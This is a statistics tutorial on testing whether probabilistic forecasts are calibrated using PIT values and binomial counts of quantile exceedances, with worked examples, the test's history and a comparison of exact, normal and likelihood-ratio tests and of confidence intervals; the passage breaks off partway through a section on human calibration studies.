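# Checking Predictive Distributions for Calibration with the Probability Integral Transform and Binomial Counts

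## Predictive distributions and what calibration asks of them

A predictive distribution is a forecast that assigns probabilities to all possible values of an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, next year's inflation or the value of a portfolio at the close of trading. Anyone with a record of such forecasts and their outcomes can check the probabilities by calculating, for each forecast, how much probability it placed at or below the value that occurred. This number, which lies between 0 and 1, is called the probability integral transform (PIT) value. If the forecasts are right, a long list of PIT values is uniform, or spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about a tenth of them fall below 0.1, about half below 0.5, and so on. To judge whether a list is close enough to uniform, the checker counts the values below a chosen threshold and compares the count with a binomial distribution,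 the same kind that describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

Forecasts of this kind are now common. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives examples from meteorology, the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report and financial risk management, where the aim is to assign probabilities to a portfolio's future value.

### Two populations

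A predictive distribution is usually written as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), F, which gives, for any value x, the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x. F rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. Its inverse gives the predicted quantiles. For example, the 10% quantile is the value below which the forecaster placed 10% of the probability, and the 50% quantile is the median. A prediction interval runs from one quantile to another, so the interval from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile is an 80% prediction interval. If y is the outcome, the PIT value is u = F(y).

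Suppose someone who lives in Canada has to guess the 2009 populations of Canada and Botswana without looking anything up. The forecaster remembers a little about Canada from geography lessons and chooses a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 32 million and a standard deviation of 2 million, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 30 and 34 million. The forecaster knows very little about Botswana, and puts half of the probability between 1 and 2 million and the other half between 2 and 10 million. Values near 2 million seem more likely than values at the ends, so each half is shaped like a right triangle that is tallest at 2 million.

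The 2009 estimates were 33.85 million for Canada and 1.95 million for Botswana.

For Canada, the outcome lies (33.85 − 32) / 2 = 0.925 standard deviations above the mean. The normal probability at or below that point is 0.82, which is the PIT value.

The calculation for Botswana requires only the area of a triangle. The lower triangle has a base of 1 (from 1 to 2 million) and must have an area of 0.5, so its height at 2 million is 1. Its sloping side has height x − 1 at any point x along the base, so the part to the left of x is a smaller triangle with base and height x − 1 and area (x − 1)²/2. At x = 1.95, that area is 0.95²/2 ≈ 0.45.

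| | Canada | Botswana |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile (millions) | 29.4 | 1.4 |
| Median (millions) | 32.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% quantile (millions) | 34.6 | 6.4 |
| Outcome (millions) | 33.85 | 1.95 |
| PIT value | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Comparing the two misses in millions of people would be nearly meaningless, because one distribution is a symmetrical bell and the other is a lopsided pair of triangles, and one country has seventeen times as many people as the other. The PIT values can be compared because they are on the same scale, and the PIT value of a forecast in degrees or dollars would be on that scale too.

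### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting and colleagues define calibration as the statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes, so it can't be judged from the forecasts alone. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so it is known before the outcomes are. The 80% intervals for Canada and Botswana are both about 5 million people wide, which is some 15% of Canada's population and two and a half times Botswana's. The Canadian forecast is therefore much sharper in relative terms.

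The simplest version of calibration concerns events that either happen or don't. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur in the long run. Similarly, if a weather forecaster issues a long series of 75% intervals for the maximum temperature in Denver, three quarters of them should contain the observed temperature. The share of intervals that contain the outcome is called their coverage. A predictive distribution contains intervals and quantiles at every level, so calibration requires that, for every p between 0 and 1, a share p of the outcomes fall below the predicted p quantile. Equivalently, the PIT values should be uniform. This property is called probabilistic calibration, or calibration for short, and it is weaker than some other properties also called calibration.

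Neither calibration nor sharpness is worth much alone. A forecaster can always be sharper by narrowing the predictive distributions, but if they are narrower than the forecaster's knowledge justifies, too many outcomes land in the tails and the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration can also be easy to achieve. Dawid observed that someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated, but of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and colleagues therefore want forecasts to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. A check on PIT values tests only the calibration.

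### Why one outcome settles so little

We can't tell from Canada's PIT value of 0.82 whether the forecast was good. The forecast is an entire curve, but we observe only a single outcome and never see the correct curve. Even an exactly correct forecast has a one in five chance of producing a PIT value above 0.8. A value of 0.99 would look worse, but correct forecasts produce values that high one time in a hundred, so someone who makes hundreds of forecasts should expect to see some.

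A PIT value of 0.45 is not a better result just because it is near the middle. It is pleasant for a single guess at Botswana's population to land near the median, but if all of a forecaster's PIT values fell between 0.4 and 0.6, the distributions would be far too wide, since half of the outcomes should fall outside the middle half of the distribution.

(There is one way for a single outcome to sink a forecast. The two triangles leave no probability at all above 10 million, so a Botswana of 11 million people would have been an event with forecast probability zero. Hardly anyone who draws such triangles means that literally.)

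We therefore have to judge a collection, and decide how far it may stray from uniform before the forecasts look wrong. Suppose someone tosses a coin 10 times and gets 8 heads. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. If it holds, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of heads and tails are equally likely. Of these, 45 contain exactly 8 heads, 10 contain 9, and 1 contains 10, so the probability of 8 or more heads is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. (For someone who would have been just as suspicious of 2 heads or fewer, the p-value is double this, 11%.) People often misread the p-value as the probability that the coin is fair.

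The counts of heads follow the binomial distribution. For n independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the probability of exactly k heads is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tosses are the heads. Nothing requires p to be one half. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sharpness* takes 100 days with an independent 80% chance of rain on each. The number of rainy days is then binomial with n = 100 and p = 0.8. It averages 80, with a standard deviation of 4, so 76 rainy days or 84 would be quite ordinary.

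If a forecaster's distributions are right, each outcome has a one-half probability of exceeding its predicted median, whatever the quantity being forecast and the shape of its distribution. Outcomes above the median can therefore be counted like heads in tosses of a fair coin. If 8 outcomes out of 10 exceed their medians, the p-value is the 5.5% just found, which is weak evidence that the distributions are wrong. With the same 80% share, the p-value falls to 0.6% for 16 outcomes out of 20 and to less than one in a billion for 80 out of 100.

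Dawid used this case to show that a small p-value counts against right probabilities and independent outcomes jointly, and that deciding which assumption failed takes further argument. A forecaster gives medians for a very large number of seemingly unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, and then learns that 80% of the true values were higher. If the medians were right and the quantities independent, the binomial probability of this result would be vanishingly small. Dawid reports an argument by Harrison (1977) for giving up independence rather than the medians, the more obvious candidate, because one person made all the assessments and that person's errors tie them together.

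### Where the check comes from

The central relation of the probability integral transform appears in Ronald Fisher's 1930 paper *Inverse Probability*, though reference works often trace the transform to the 1932 edition of his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. Fisher wanted to make probability statements about an unknown constant of a population, written θ, without first assuming a probability distribution for it. He was not concerned with forecasts. He took a statistic T, a number calculated from a sample, and wrote the probability that T falls below a given value as P = F(T, θ). Setting P to 0.95 gives the 95% value of T for each θ. Whatever θ is, T exceeds its 95% value in 5% of samples, which Fisher called a "perfectly objective fact".

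Fisher's example was a correlation of 0.99 calculated from only four pairs of observations. In his table, 0.99 is the 95% value when the true correlation is about 0.765. The true correlation can be lower than that only if the sample was one of the 1 in 20 whose correlation exceeds the 95% value. Fisher added that the 5% holds over a series of samples "from the same or from different populations". This matters for forecasting because it lets one count include cases with different distributions. The encyclopedia article *Fiducial Inference* explains the link through the probability integral transformation, by which F(T, θ), as a function of the continuous statistic T, has a uniform distribution.

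In the same paper, Fisher pointed out that expressing a quantity on another scale generally moves the mean of its distribution to a different point, but leaves the median, deciles and centiles in place if the new scale preserves the order of the values. A PIT value is therefore the same whether the forecaster works in people, millions or logarithms. Fisher also restricted the argument to continuous quantities. With counts, F increases in jumps, so the 5% is no longer exact.

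Tests built on the transform followed within a few years. Karl Pearson's *On a method of determining whether a sample of size n* (1933) proposed a test of whether a sample came at random from a population with a known probability integral (an older name for the CDF). His son Egon Pearson's *The probability integral transformation for testing goodness of fit* (1938) compared the tests of Fisher, Karl Pearson and Jerzy Neyman, and warned that intuitions formed on bell curves hardly apply to a uniform variable.

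All of this dealt with one variable at a time. In 1952 Murray Rosenblatt, in *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation*, extended it to several variables that depend on one another. The first variable goes through its own CDF, the second through its CDF given the first, the third through its CDF given the first two, and so on. The resulting numbers are uniform and independent, even though the original variables were dependent. Rosenblatt acknowledged that k variables can be taken in k! orders, so an experimenter could try them all and keep the most convenient. Daily forecasts have an order fixed by date, and each one already takes account of the earlier outcomes, as Rosenblatt's construction requires.

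This way of judging forecasters comes from Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), which set out the "prequential" approach, a name that blends "predictive" and "sequential". Gneiting and colleagues credit that paper with both the use of PIT values for assessing forecasts and the principle behind it. According to that principle, as stated in Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* (1999), a criterion for judging a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that occurred, whatever strategy produced the forecasts.

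The principle rules out comparing outcomes with probabilities the forecaster never issued. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each evening for the following day and has a complete model of the weather. On the first evening, the model also implies a probability that it will rain on day 30. A critic might want to compare that probability with the weather on day 30, but the forecaster never issued it, and two models that agree on every issued forecast can disagree about it. PIT values satisfy the principle because they are computed only from F and y. The check is therefore the same whether the forecaster used a supercomputer or a hunch, and it doesn't take into account how sound the reasoning behind a forecast was.

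Economists took up the method after Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) applied it to daily S&P 500 returns in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*. They argued for testing whether a forecast is correct instead of ranking forecasts against each other, because no ranking of two wrong forecasts will suit every user. Suppose one forecast has the right centre but is much too wide, and another has the right width but the wrong centre. A user whose decision depends on the average outcome will do better with the first, while a user whose decision depends on the average of the squared outcome may do better with the second. A correct forecast is at least as good as any other for every user.

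Diebold and colleagues noted that the correct distribution is "never observed, even after the fact". They got around this problem with the probability integral transform (PIT), whose history they traced back at least to Rosenblatt. If each day's forecast matches the true distribution given everything that came before, the PIT values are uniform and independent of one another, and both properties can be checked using a record of forecasts and outcomes.

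## Why the transform makes outcomes uniform

If a forecast is right, its PIT value is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the forecast. The CDF rises from left to right and equals 0.1 at the forecast's 10% quantile, so an outcome is at or below that quantile exactly when its PIT value is at or below 0.1. If the forecast is right, the outcome lands there with probability 10%, so the PIT value is at or below 0.1 with probability 10%. The same holds for every other quantile, so the PIT value is at or below p with probability p for every p between 0 and 1, which is the definition of a uniform distribution on that interval.

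PIT values and quantiles thus describe the same position in two ways. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, notes that an outcome at the forecast median has a PIT value of 0.5 and an outcome at the 90th percentile has a PIT value of 0.9. Canada's population lay between the forecast's 80% and 90% quantiles, so its PIT value was between 0.8 and 0.9.

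### The proof

Let Y be the outcome before anyone knows it, and let U = F(Y) be its PIT value. Suppose that F is continuous (it has no jumps) and strictly increasing (it has no flat stretches). Then for each p between 0 and 1 there is exactly one quantile q with F(q) = p. Because F preserves order, "Y ≤ q" and "F(Y) ≤ p" are the same event, so

P(U ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ q) = F(q) = p.

Only the second equals sign requires the forecast to be right. The others hold for any forecast, good or bad.

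A lopsided pair of triangles and a bell curve both come out flat because F gives each range of outcomes a share of the PIT scale equal to its probability. F stretches the regions where the forecaster expects many outcomes and squeezes those where the forecaster expects few. In the forecast for Botswana, the range from 1.9 to 2.0 million people has a probability of 0.095, so F spreads it over 0.095 of the PIT scale. The range from 9 to 10 million is ten times as wide but has a probability of only 0.008, so F squeezes it into 0.008 of the scale.

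Where the CDF is flat, more than one value can serve as the quantile q. Suppose a courier will come either between 9 and 11 in the morning or between 2 and 4 in the afternoon, with equal probability. The CDF reaches 0.5 at 11 and stays there until 2, so every time from 11 to 2 is a median. If we let q be 2, the latest median, the proof works as before. An arrival at or before q has F(y) ≤ 0.5 because F never decreases, and an arrival after q has F(y) > 0.5 because q is the last time at which F equals 0.5. If we chose 11 instead, a delivery at noon would come after q but still have a PIT value of 0.5. This doesn't change P(U ≤ p), because deliveries in the gap have probability zero if the forecast is right.

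Jumps in F cause a bigger problem because F then skips some values of p, so PIT values for counts, such as the number of storms in a season, need an adjustment.

### The converse, for one distribution

Now suppose that the forecast is F but the outcome really follows another distribution, G. The event U ≤ p is still the event Y ≤ q, but its probability is now G(q). Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, write this as

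P(U ≤ p) = G(F⁻¹(p)),

where F⁻¹(p) is the predicted p quantile. For example, take a normal forecast with the right mean but half the right standard deviation. Its 10% quantile is 1.28 forecast standard deviations below the mean, which is only 0.64 true standard deviations. The outcome falls below that point 26% of the time, so 26% of the PIT values are below 0.1.

If U is uniform, then G(F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p. Substituting x = F⁻¹(p) gives G(x) = F(x) for every x, so the forecast was right.

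That argument assumes that F is strictly increasing. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, observe that many textbooks state the forward result, and they give a short proof of the converse that also covers flat stretches. It traps the true probability between two copies of F(x). If F(Y) is uniform, then for any x

F(x) = P(F(Y) < F(x)) ≤ P(Y ≤ x) ≤ P(F(Y) ≤ F(x)) = F(x).

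The equalities at the two ends hold because a uniform random number falls below F(x), or at or below it, with probability F(x). The first inequality holds because F(Y) can be smaller than F(x) only if Y is smaller than x. The second holds because F(Y) can't exceed F(x) when Y is at or below x. Both ends equal F(x), so P(Y ≤ x), which lies between them, must also equal F(x).

The converse applies to a single forecast distribution F and a single outcome distribution G, but forecasters rarely issue the same distribution every time. Over a collection of forecasts, the share of PIT values at or below p is the average of G(F⁻¹(p)) across the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues call forecasts probabilistically calibrated if this average approaches p as the number of forecasts grows. The average can equal p even when every forecast is wrong. Suppose the probability that a PIT value is at or below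 p is p² for half of the forecasts and 2p − p² for the other half. At p = 0.1 these probabilities are 1% and 19%, which average 10%. The average is p at every other level too, so the PIT values are uniform over the collection.

### Pooling forecasts of different shapes

If each forecast is right, every PIT value has the same uniform distribution, so values from forecasts about Canada, Botswana and tomorrow's rainfall can be pooled. This remains true if the forecasts vary unpredictably, because each PIT value is uniform given the forecast that was made.

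A forecast is usually considered right, or ideal, if it equals the distribution of the outcome given the information the forecaster has, so two experts who know different amounts can issue different forecasts that are both ideal. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, recall that any ideal forecast is probabilistically calibrated.

*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2017) gives an example in which two forecasters issue different forecasts for the same outcome, and both get uniform PIT values even though one knows more than the other. A random procedure first draws a number ν between 5 and 20, then a variance from a distribution that depends on ν, and finally an outcome from a normal distribution with mean zero and that variance. The first forecaster knows the variance and issues the normal distribution. The second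 knows only ν and issues a t distribution, a bell-like curve whose heavier tails allow for the unknown variance.

### Dependent outcomes, independent PIT values

Treating counts of PIT values as binomial also requires the values to be independent. It is less obvious that this condition holds, because successive outcomes are often related. Hot days tend to follow hot days, for example, and turbulent days on the stock market tend to cluster.

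Suppose that each evening a forecaster issues the correct distribution for the next day's outcome, given everything that has happened so far. The outcome is then a draw from that distribution, so its PIT value is uniform whatever came before, whether a heatwave or a cold snap. The past, including all earlier PIT values, therefore gives no information about the next PIT value, so the PIT values are independent.

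In symbols, let U₁ and U₂ be the PIT values on two successive days, and let v and w be any two levels between 0 and 1. Then

P(U₁ ≤ v and U₂ ≤ w) = P(U₁ ≤ v) × P(U₂ ≤ w given U₁ ≤ v) = v × w.

The last factor is w because U₂ is uniform given any past, including one in which U₁ ≤ v. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel apply this argument day by day to the whole sequence in *Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration*.

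Diebold and colleagues proved the same result with densities. The true joint density of the outcomes is the product of each day's density conditional on the days before. Dividing this by the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of the PIT values with respect to the outcomes gives the joint density of the PIT values. A day's PIT value doesn't depend on later outcomes, so the matrix is triangular and its determinant is the product of the forecast densities. The joint density of the PIT values is therefore the product of the daily ratios of true density to forecast density. If the forecasts are right, every ratio is 1, so the joint density is 1 everywhere and the PIT values are independent and uniform.

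Suppose, for example, that a series follows a random walk, in which each day's value is the previous day's value plus an independent step from the standard normal distribution. The values are strongly dependent, and they can drift far from where they began and stay there. The correct forecast for tomorrow accounts for all of this dependence because it is a normal distribution centred on today's value, with a standard deviation of 1. The PIT value therefore depends only on how large tomorrow's step is compared with other steps. Since the steps are independent, the PIT values are too.

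Each day, the PIT value therefore has probability p of being at or below p, regardless of what happened before. Strähl and Ziegel state this as a condition at every level p, and it lets a checker compare the number of such days with a binomial distribution.

Many forecasters use information besides past outcomes, such as satellite images for weather forecasts or the opinions of the Monetary Policy Committee for the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. The argument still holds if each forecast is right given all the information so far, including this outside information. Strähl and Ziegel prove the stronger result that the PIT values remain uniform and independent even for someone who knows all the outside information the forecaster had by the time of the last forecast. They assume that outside information arriving later reveals nothing more about earlier outcomes. In their weather example,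 running a numerical model for longer to forecast the day after tomorrow has no influence on tomorrow's temperature.

Part of the converse also holds when the PIT values are independent. Suppose that a forecaster uses only past outcomes, that the forecast CDFs are strictly increasing, and that the PIT values are uniform and independent. The first forecast is fixed, so the first PIT value determines the first outcome. That outcome determines the second forecast, so the second PIT value determines the second outcome, and so on. Knowing the past PIT values is therefore the same as knowing the past outcomes. Given that past, the next forecast is a single known distribution and the next PIT value is uniform, so the forecast is right by the converse for one distribution. Arnold and colleagues cite a theorem of Gneiting and Resin to this effect, which does not extend to forecasters who use outside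 information.

### Ignoring the past, or looking further ahead

A forecaster who ignores the past can have uniform PIT values that are not independent. Suppose that the daily temperature, measured as a deviation from the seasonal norm, has a standard normal distribution over the long run and a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next. A forecaster who issues the standard normal distribution every day matches the long-run distribution, so the PIT values are uniform. But after a PIT value of 0.9, the next day's temperature has a 96% chance of being above the median, whereas it would have a 50% chance if the PIT values were independent.

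Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 daily returns whose volatility changed over time. They estimated the overall distribution from the first 4,000 days and used it as the forecast for each of the remaining 4,000. The histogram of the PIT values was almost perfectly flat, but the squared distances of the PIT values from their average were strongly correlated over time because extreme values clustered in the volatile periods. In a 2021 blog post, *Unconditional and Conditional Density Forecast Calibration*, Diebold stressed that uniformity is only part of the 1998 result and that independence must also be checked.

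When forecasts are made several steps ahead, neighbouring PIT values tend to be high or low together, even if each forecast uses all the available information and each PIT value is uniform. Suppose a forecaster predicts Wednesday's temperature on Monday and Thursday's temperature on Tuesday. If warm air arrives unexpectedly on Wednesday, both temperatures are likely to be high relative to their forecasts, because the forecaster made the second forecast before the warm air arrived.

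In the random walk, the error in a two-day-ahead forecast is the sum of two daily steps. Forecasts issued on consecutive days share one of these steps, while those issued two days apart share none, so taking every second PIT value restores independence. For forecasts h days ahead, the same is true of taking every h-th value. Diebold and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the PIT values into h series and testing each one.

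### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the forecasts are right, which is the claim under test. It also assumes that the outcome is continuous, that each forecast was fixed before its outcome, and that nobody chose the cases by looking at the outcomes.

Fixing the forecast first matters because a distribution fitted to the outcomes has already adapted to them. Suppose someone "forecasts" two outcomes with a normal distribution centred on their average. One outcome is then always above the median and the other below. Under a correct forecast fixed in advance, two independent outcomes would split this way only half of the time, just as two fair coins show one head and one tail half of the time. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) corrects existing forecasts using one set of outcomes and evaluates the corrections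 on another, requiring that the outcomes in the final evaluation play no part in fitting or choosing the corrections.

Picking cases by their outcomes can make perfect forecasts look bad. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20 °C on each of 100 cool days and anywhere from 15 to 25 °C on each of 100 warm days, and the forecaster gives exactly these distributions. A newspaper then reviews only the days hotter than 18 °C. A cool day is hotter than 18 °C if its PIT value is above 0.8, and a warm day is if its PIT value is above 0.3. The expected numbers of days are as follows.

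| PIT value | All 200 days | Days above 18 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 40 |

Of the 90 days in the review, only 22% have a PIT value below 0.5, and 44% have one above 0.8, so the newspaper would conclude that the forecaster keeps underestimating the heat. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how looking at forecasts only after extreme events rewards forecasters for exaggerating the extremes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that keeping all the cases but sorting them by outcome is no better. In the example, every day below 15 °C has a PIT value under 0.5 and every day above 20 °C has one over 0.5, so the forecaster seems to predict too much heat on cold days and too little on hot ones.

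Correct forecasts still give uniform PIT values when the days are selected by something known when the forecast was issued, provided the forecast took it into account. For example, the newspaper could review only the days with a forecast median above some value.

Someone who really cares about the days above 18 °C can rescale the PIT values. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*, replace F(y) with

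(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

for each outcome y above a threshold t. This is the PIT value under the forecast's own distribution for outcomes above t, so the original proof applies to it. An outcome of 19 °C has an ordinary PIT value of 0.9 on a cool day and 0.4 on a warm one. The rescaled values are 0.5 and 0.14, because 19 is halfway from 18 to 20 but only a seventh of the way from 18 to 25. When Allen and colleagues simulated 100,000 outcomes with ideal forecasts, the ordinary PIT values of the outcomes above a threshold were heavily skewed, while the rescaled ones were uniform.

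The rescaled values show only whether the forecaster correctly predicted how far outcomes would exceed the threshold. A forecaster who gave hot days half their true probability could still pass, so Allen and colleagues recommend a separate check of how often outcomes exceed the threshold.

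## Counting outcomes below one predicted quantile

The simplest test of calibration uses a single level p, say 10%. The checker counts the forecasts whose outcomes fell at or below the predicted 10% quantile. Counting the PIT values at or below p gives the same total.

Suppose the forecasts are right and the PIT values are independent. Each entry is then 1 with probability p, whatever the other entries are. Any list of k ones and n − k zeros has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) such lists, so the total has the binomial distribution introduced with the coin tosses, written Binomial(n, p).

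The mean and variance of the total follow from those of a single entry. Each entry has mean p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the squared entry also has mean p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Means always add, and variances add when the entries are independent, so the total has mean np and variance np(1 − p). With 100 forecasts and p = 10%, the expected count is 10, the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3.

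Bank regulators use similar counts, but of outcomes above a predicted quantile. A bank's 99% value-at-risk for tomorrow is the 99% quantile of its forecast for tomorrow's loss, and an exceedance is a day with a larger loss. According to *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2018), US banks reported only their exceedances at the 99% level before 2013. A new rule then required them to report each day's PIT value, which lets a regulator count exceedances at any level. The paper also mentions a sample of Canadian banks from 1999 to 2005 with only 2 exceedances in 7,354 observations. Correct forecasts would have produced about 74, with a standard deviation of 8.5 if the observations were independent. A count this low shows that the banks had greatly overstated their risk.

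### Counting inside an interval

The same argument applies to a central prediction interval, which leaves equal probability on each side. An interval of level λ runs from the (1 − λ)/2 quantile to the (1 + λ)/2 quantile, so a correct forecast has a PIT value in that range with probability λ, and the number of outcomes inside their intervals is Binomial(n, λ). *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) uses this count for a pass-or-fail check on systems such as robots, where overconfidence can be dangerous. With 100 outcomes and 80% intervals, the expected count is 80, with a standard deviation of 4. If the count is far lower, the intervals are too narrow on average, and if it is far higher, they are too wide.

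Counting the outcomes inside prediction intervals can fail to reveal forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. Suppose that 17 of 100 outcomes fall below their 10% quantiles and 3 fall above their 90% quantiles. The 80% intervals then contain exactly 80 outcomes, the expected number, but the forecasts appear to be too high. If 17 outcomes had fallen on each side, only 66 would have been inside, and the distributions would have appeared too narrow.

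### Seventeen out of a hundred

If the forecaster is right, the expected count is 10. To test whether 17 is too many, we add exact binomial probabilities with n = 100 and p = 0.1. The probability of exactly 17 is 0.0106, of 18 is 0.0054, of 19 is 0.0026, and of 20 or more is 0.0020, so the probability of 17 or more is 0.0206. Doubling this to allow for suspiciously low counts, as with the coin, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.041.

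Doubling is a convention. One alternative is to add the probability of 3 or fewer, since 3 is as far below 10 as 17 is above it. That probability is only 0.0078, and adding it gives a p-value of 0.028. The distribution is lopsided because the count can't go below 0 but can go far above 10, so the two tails differ.

A common shortcut treats the count as normal. MathWorks' *Overview of VaR Backtesting* gives the formula

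z = (x − np) / √(np(1 − p)),

where x is the observed count. Here z = (17 − 10)/3 = 2.33, and a standard normal variable is at least that far from zero, in either direction, with probability 0.020. This is half the exact p-value, for two reasons. The normal curve is continuous while counts are whole numbers, so the bar for 17 in a bar chart of the binomial distribution stretches from 16.5 to 17.5. Measuring from 16.5 gives z = 2.17 and a p-value of 0.030. Most of the remaining gap comes from the lopsidedness, because a symmetrical curve has too little probability in the longer upper tail.

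The standard test in finance comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how well two rates explain the data, using the statistic

LR = −2 ln [ pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ / ((x/n)ˣ(1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ) ].

The numerator is the probability of the observed list of ones and zeros if the forecasts are right. Each of the x ones contributes a factor p, and each of the n − x zeros contributes 1 − p. The denominator is the probability of the same list if the true rate is x/n, the observed share, which is the rate that makes the list most probable. The ratio is therefore never more than 1. It equals 1 when the observed share is exactly p, and it shrinks as the two move apart. In the example, the ratio is 0.100, so the list is ten times as probable under a rate of 17% as under a rate of 10%. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums:

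LR = 2 × [17 × ln(0.17/0.10) + 83 × ln(0.83/0.90)] = 2 × (9.02 − 6.72) = 4.60.

If the forecasts are right and n is large, LR approximately follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. The p-value for LR = 4.60 is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable is more than √4.60 ≈ 2.14 away from zero, which is 0.032.

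Kupiec's statistic, LR, comes closer to the exact answer than the plain normal approximation because it partly accounts for the skew of the binomial distribution. Counts of 17 and 3 both give a squared z of 5.44, but LR is 4.60 for 17 and 7.31 for 3. The larger value for 3 is correct because 3 is the more surprising count.

The choice of method matters most near the threshold for rejecting the forecasts. The table adds the p-values for a count of 16.

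| Method | p-value for 16 | p-value for 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact upper tail, doubled | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Kupiec's likelihood ratio | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Normal approximation | 0.046 | 0.020 |

At the 0.05 level, the normal approximation rejects a forecast when the count is 16, but the other two methods do not. All three reject at 4 or fewer. The normal approximation rejects correct forecasts 6.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the other two methods. No cut-off here gives exactly 5%, because moving it by one outcome adds or removes the entire probability of that count. Since any statistical software can add up the binomial probabilities, there is little reason to use an approximation for a single count.

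Kupiec also proposed a test based only on the time until the first exceedance, and MathWorks points out that this ignores everything that happens afterwards. The test's chi-square approximation can also be poor. If the first outcome falls below its 10% quantile, the exceedance rate with the highest likelihood is 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1/1 and LR is 4.61. The p-value is again 0.032, although the first outcome has a 10% chance of falling below a correct 10% quantile.

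### A range for the true rate

To see how bad the forecasts might be, we need a range of plausible values for the true rate as well as a test of p = 10%. The true rate is the share of outcomes that would fall below the 10% quantiles if the forecaster continued in the same way for a very long time. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

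Clopper and Pearson's exact interval contains every rate that the doubled binomial test would not reject at the 5% level. Its lower end is the rate at which 17 or more outcomes would have probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 17 or fewer would. For 17 out of 100, the interval runs from 10.2% to 25.8%. It only just excludes 10%, consistent with the p-value of 0.041. Outcomes might fall below the forecaster's quantiles only slightly more often than they should, or about two and a half times as often.

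Many textbooks instead take the observed share plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors:

x/n ± 1.96 × √((x/n)(1 − x/n)/n).

This gives an interval of 9.6% to 24.4%, which includes 10%, even though the normal test rejected 10% with a p-value of 0.020. They disagree because the test calculates the standard error from the rate of 10% (3 percentage points), while the interval calculates it from the observed 17% (3.8 points). The Wilson interval avoids this conflict because it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate, and it runs from 10.9% to 25.5%.

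Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the textbook interval behaves erratically even in large samples. With 100 trials, it contains a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of samples, but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. This happens because 100 trials can produce only 101 different counts, and therefore only 101 intervals. The interval for a count of 6, which occurs in about 4% of samples, ends at 10.65%, so it contains 10.6% but not 10.7%.

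Collecting more data can even make the textbook interval less reliable. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but 79.2% of the time with 592. For a count of 1, the extra trial lowers the interval's upper end from just above 0.5% to just below it, so the interval misses the true rate whenever that count occurs, which is about 15% of the time. Checks of extreme quantiles involve rates this low.

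The Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate, but to guarantee this, the chance usually has to be higher. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar Bayesian interval, for 40 trials or fewer. For larger samples they suggest a simpler formula that, at the 95% level, amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data before applying the textbook method. The waste is small in our example: if the true rate is 10%, the Clopper–Pearson interval from 100 forecasts contains it 95.6% of the time.

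### What counts show about human judges

When people give quantiles for quantities they don't know, far too many of the true values fall outside the range those quantiles span. The best-known evidence is in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), which had circulated as a draft since 1969. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the experiments. The participants were mostly students on Harvard Business School courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. They answered ten questions, such as what share of the students filling in the questionnaire preferred bourbon to Scotch. For each question, they gave a median, a 25% quantile, a 75% quantile and two extreme values.

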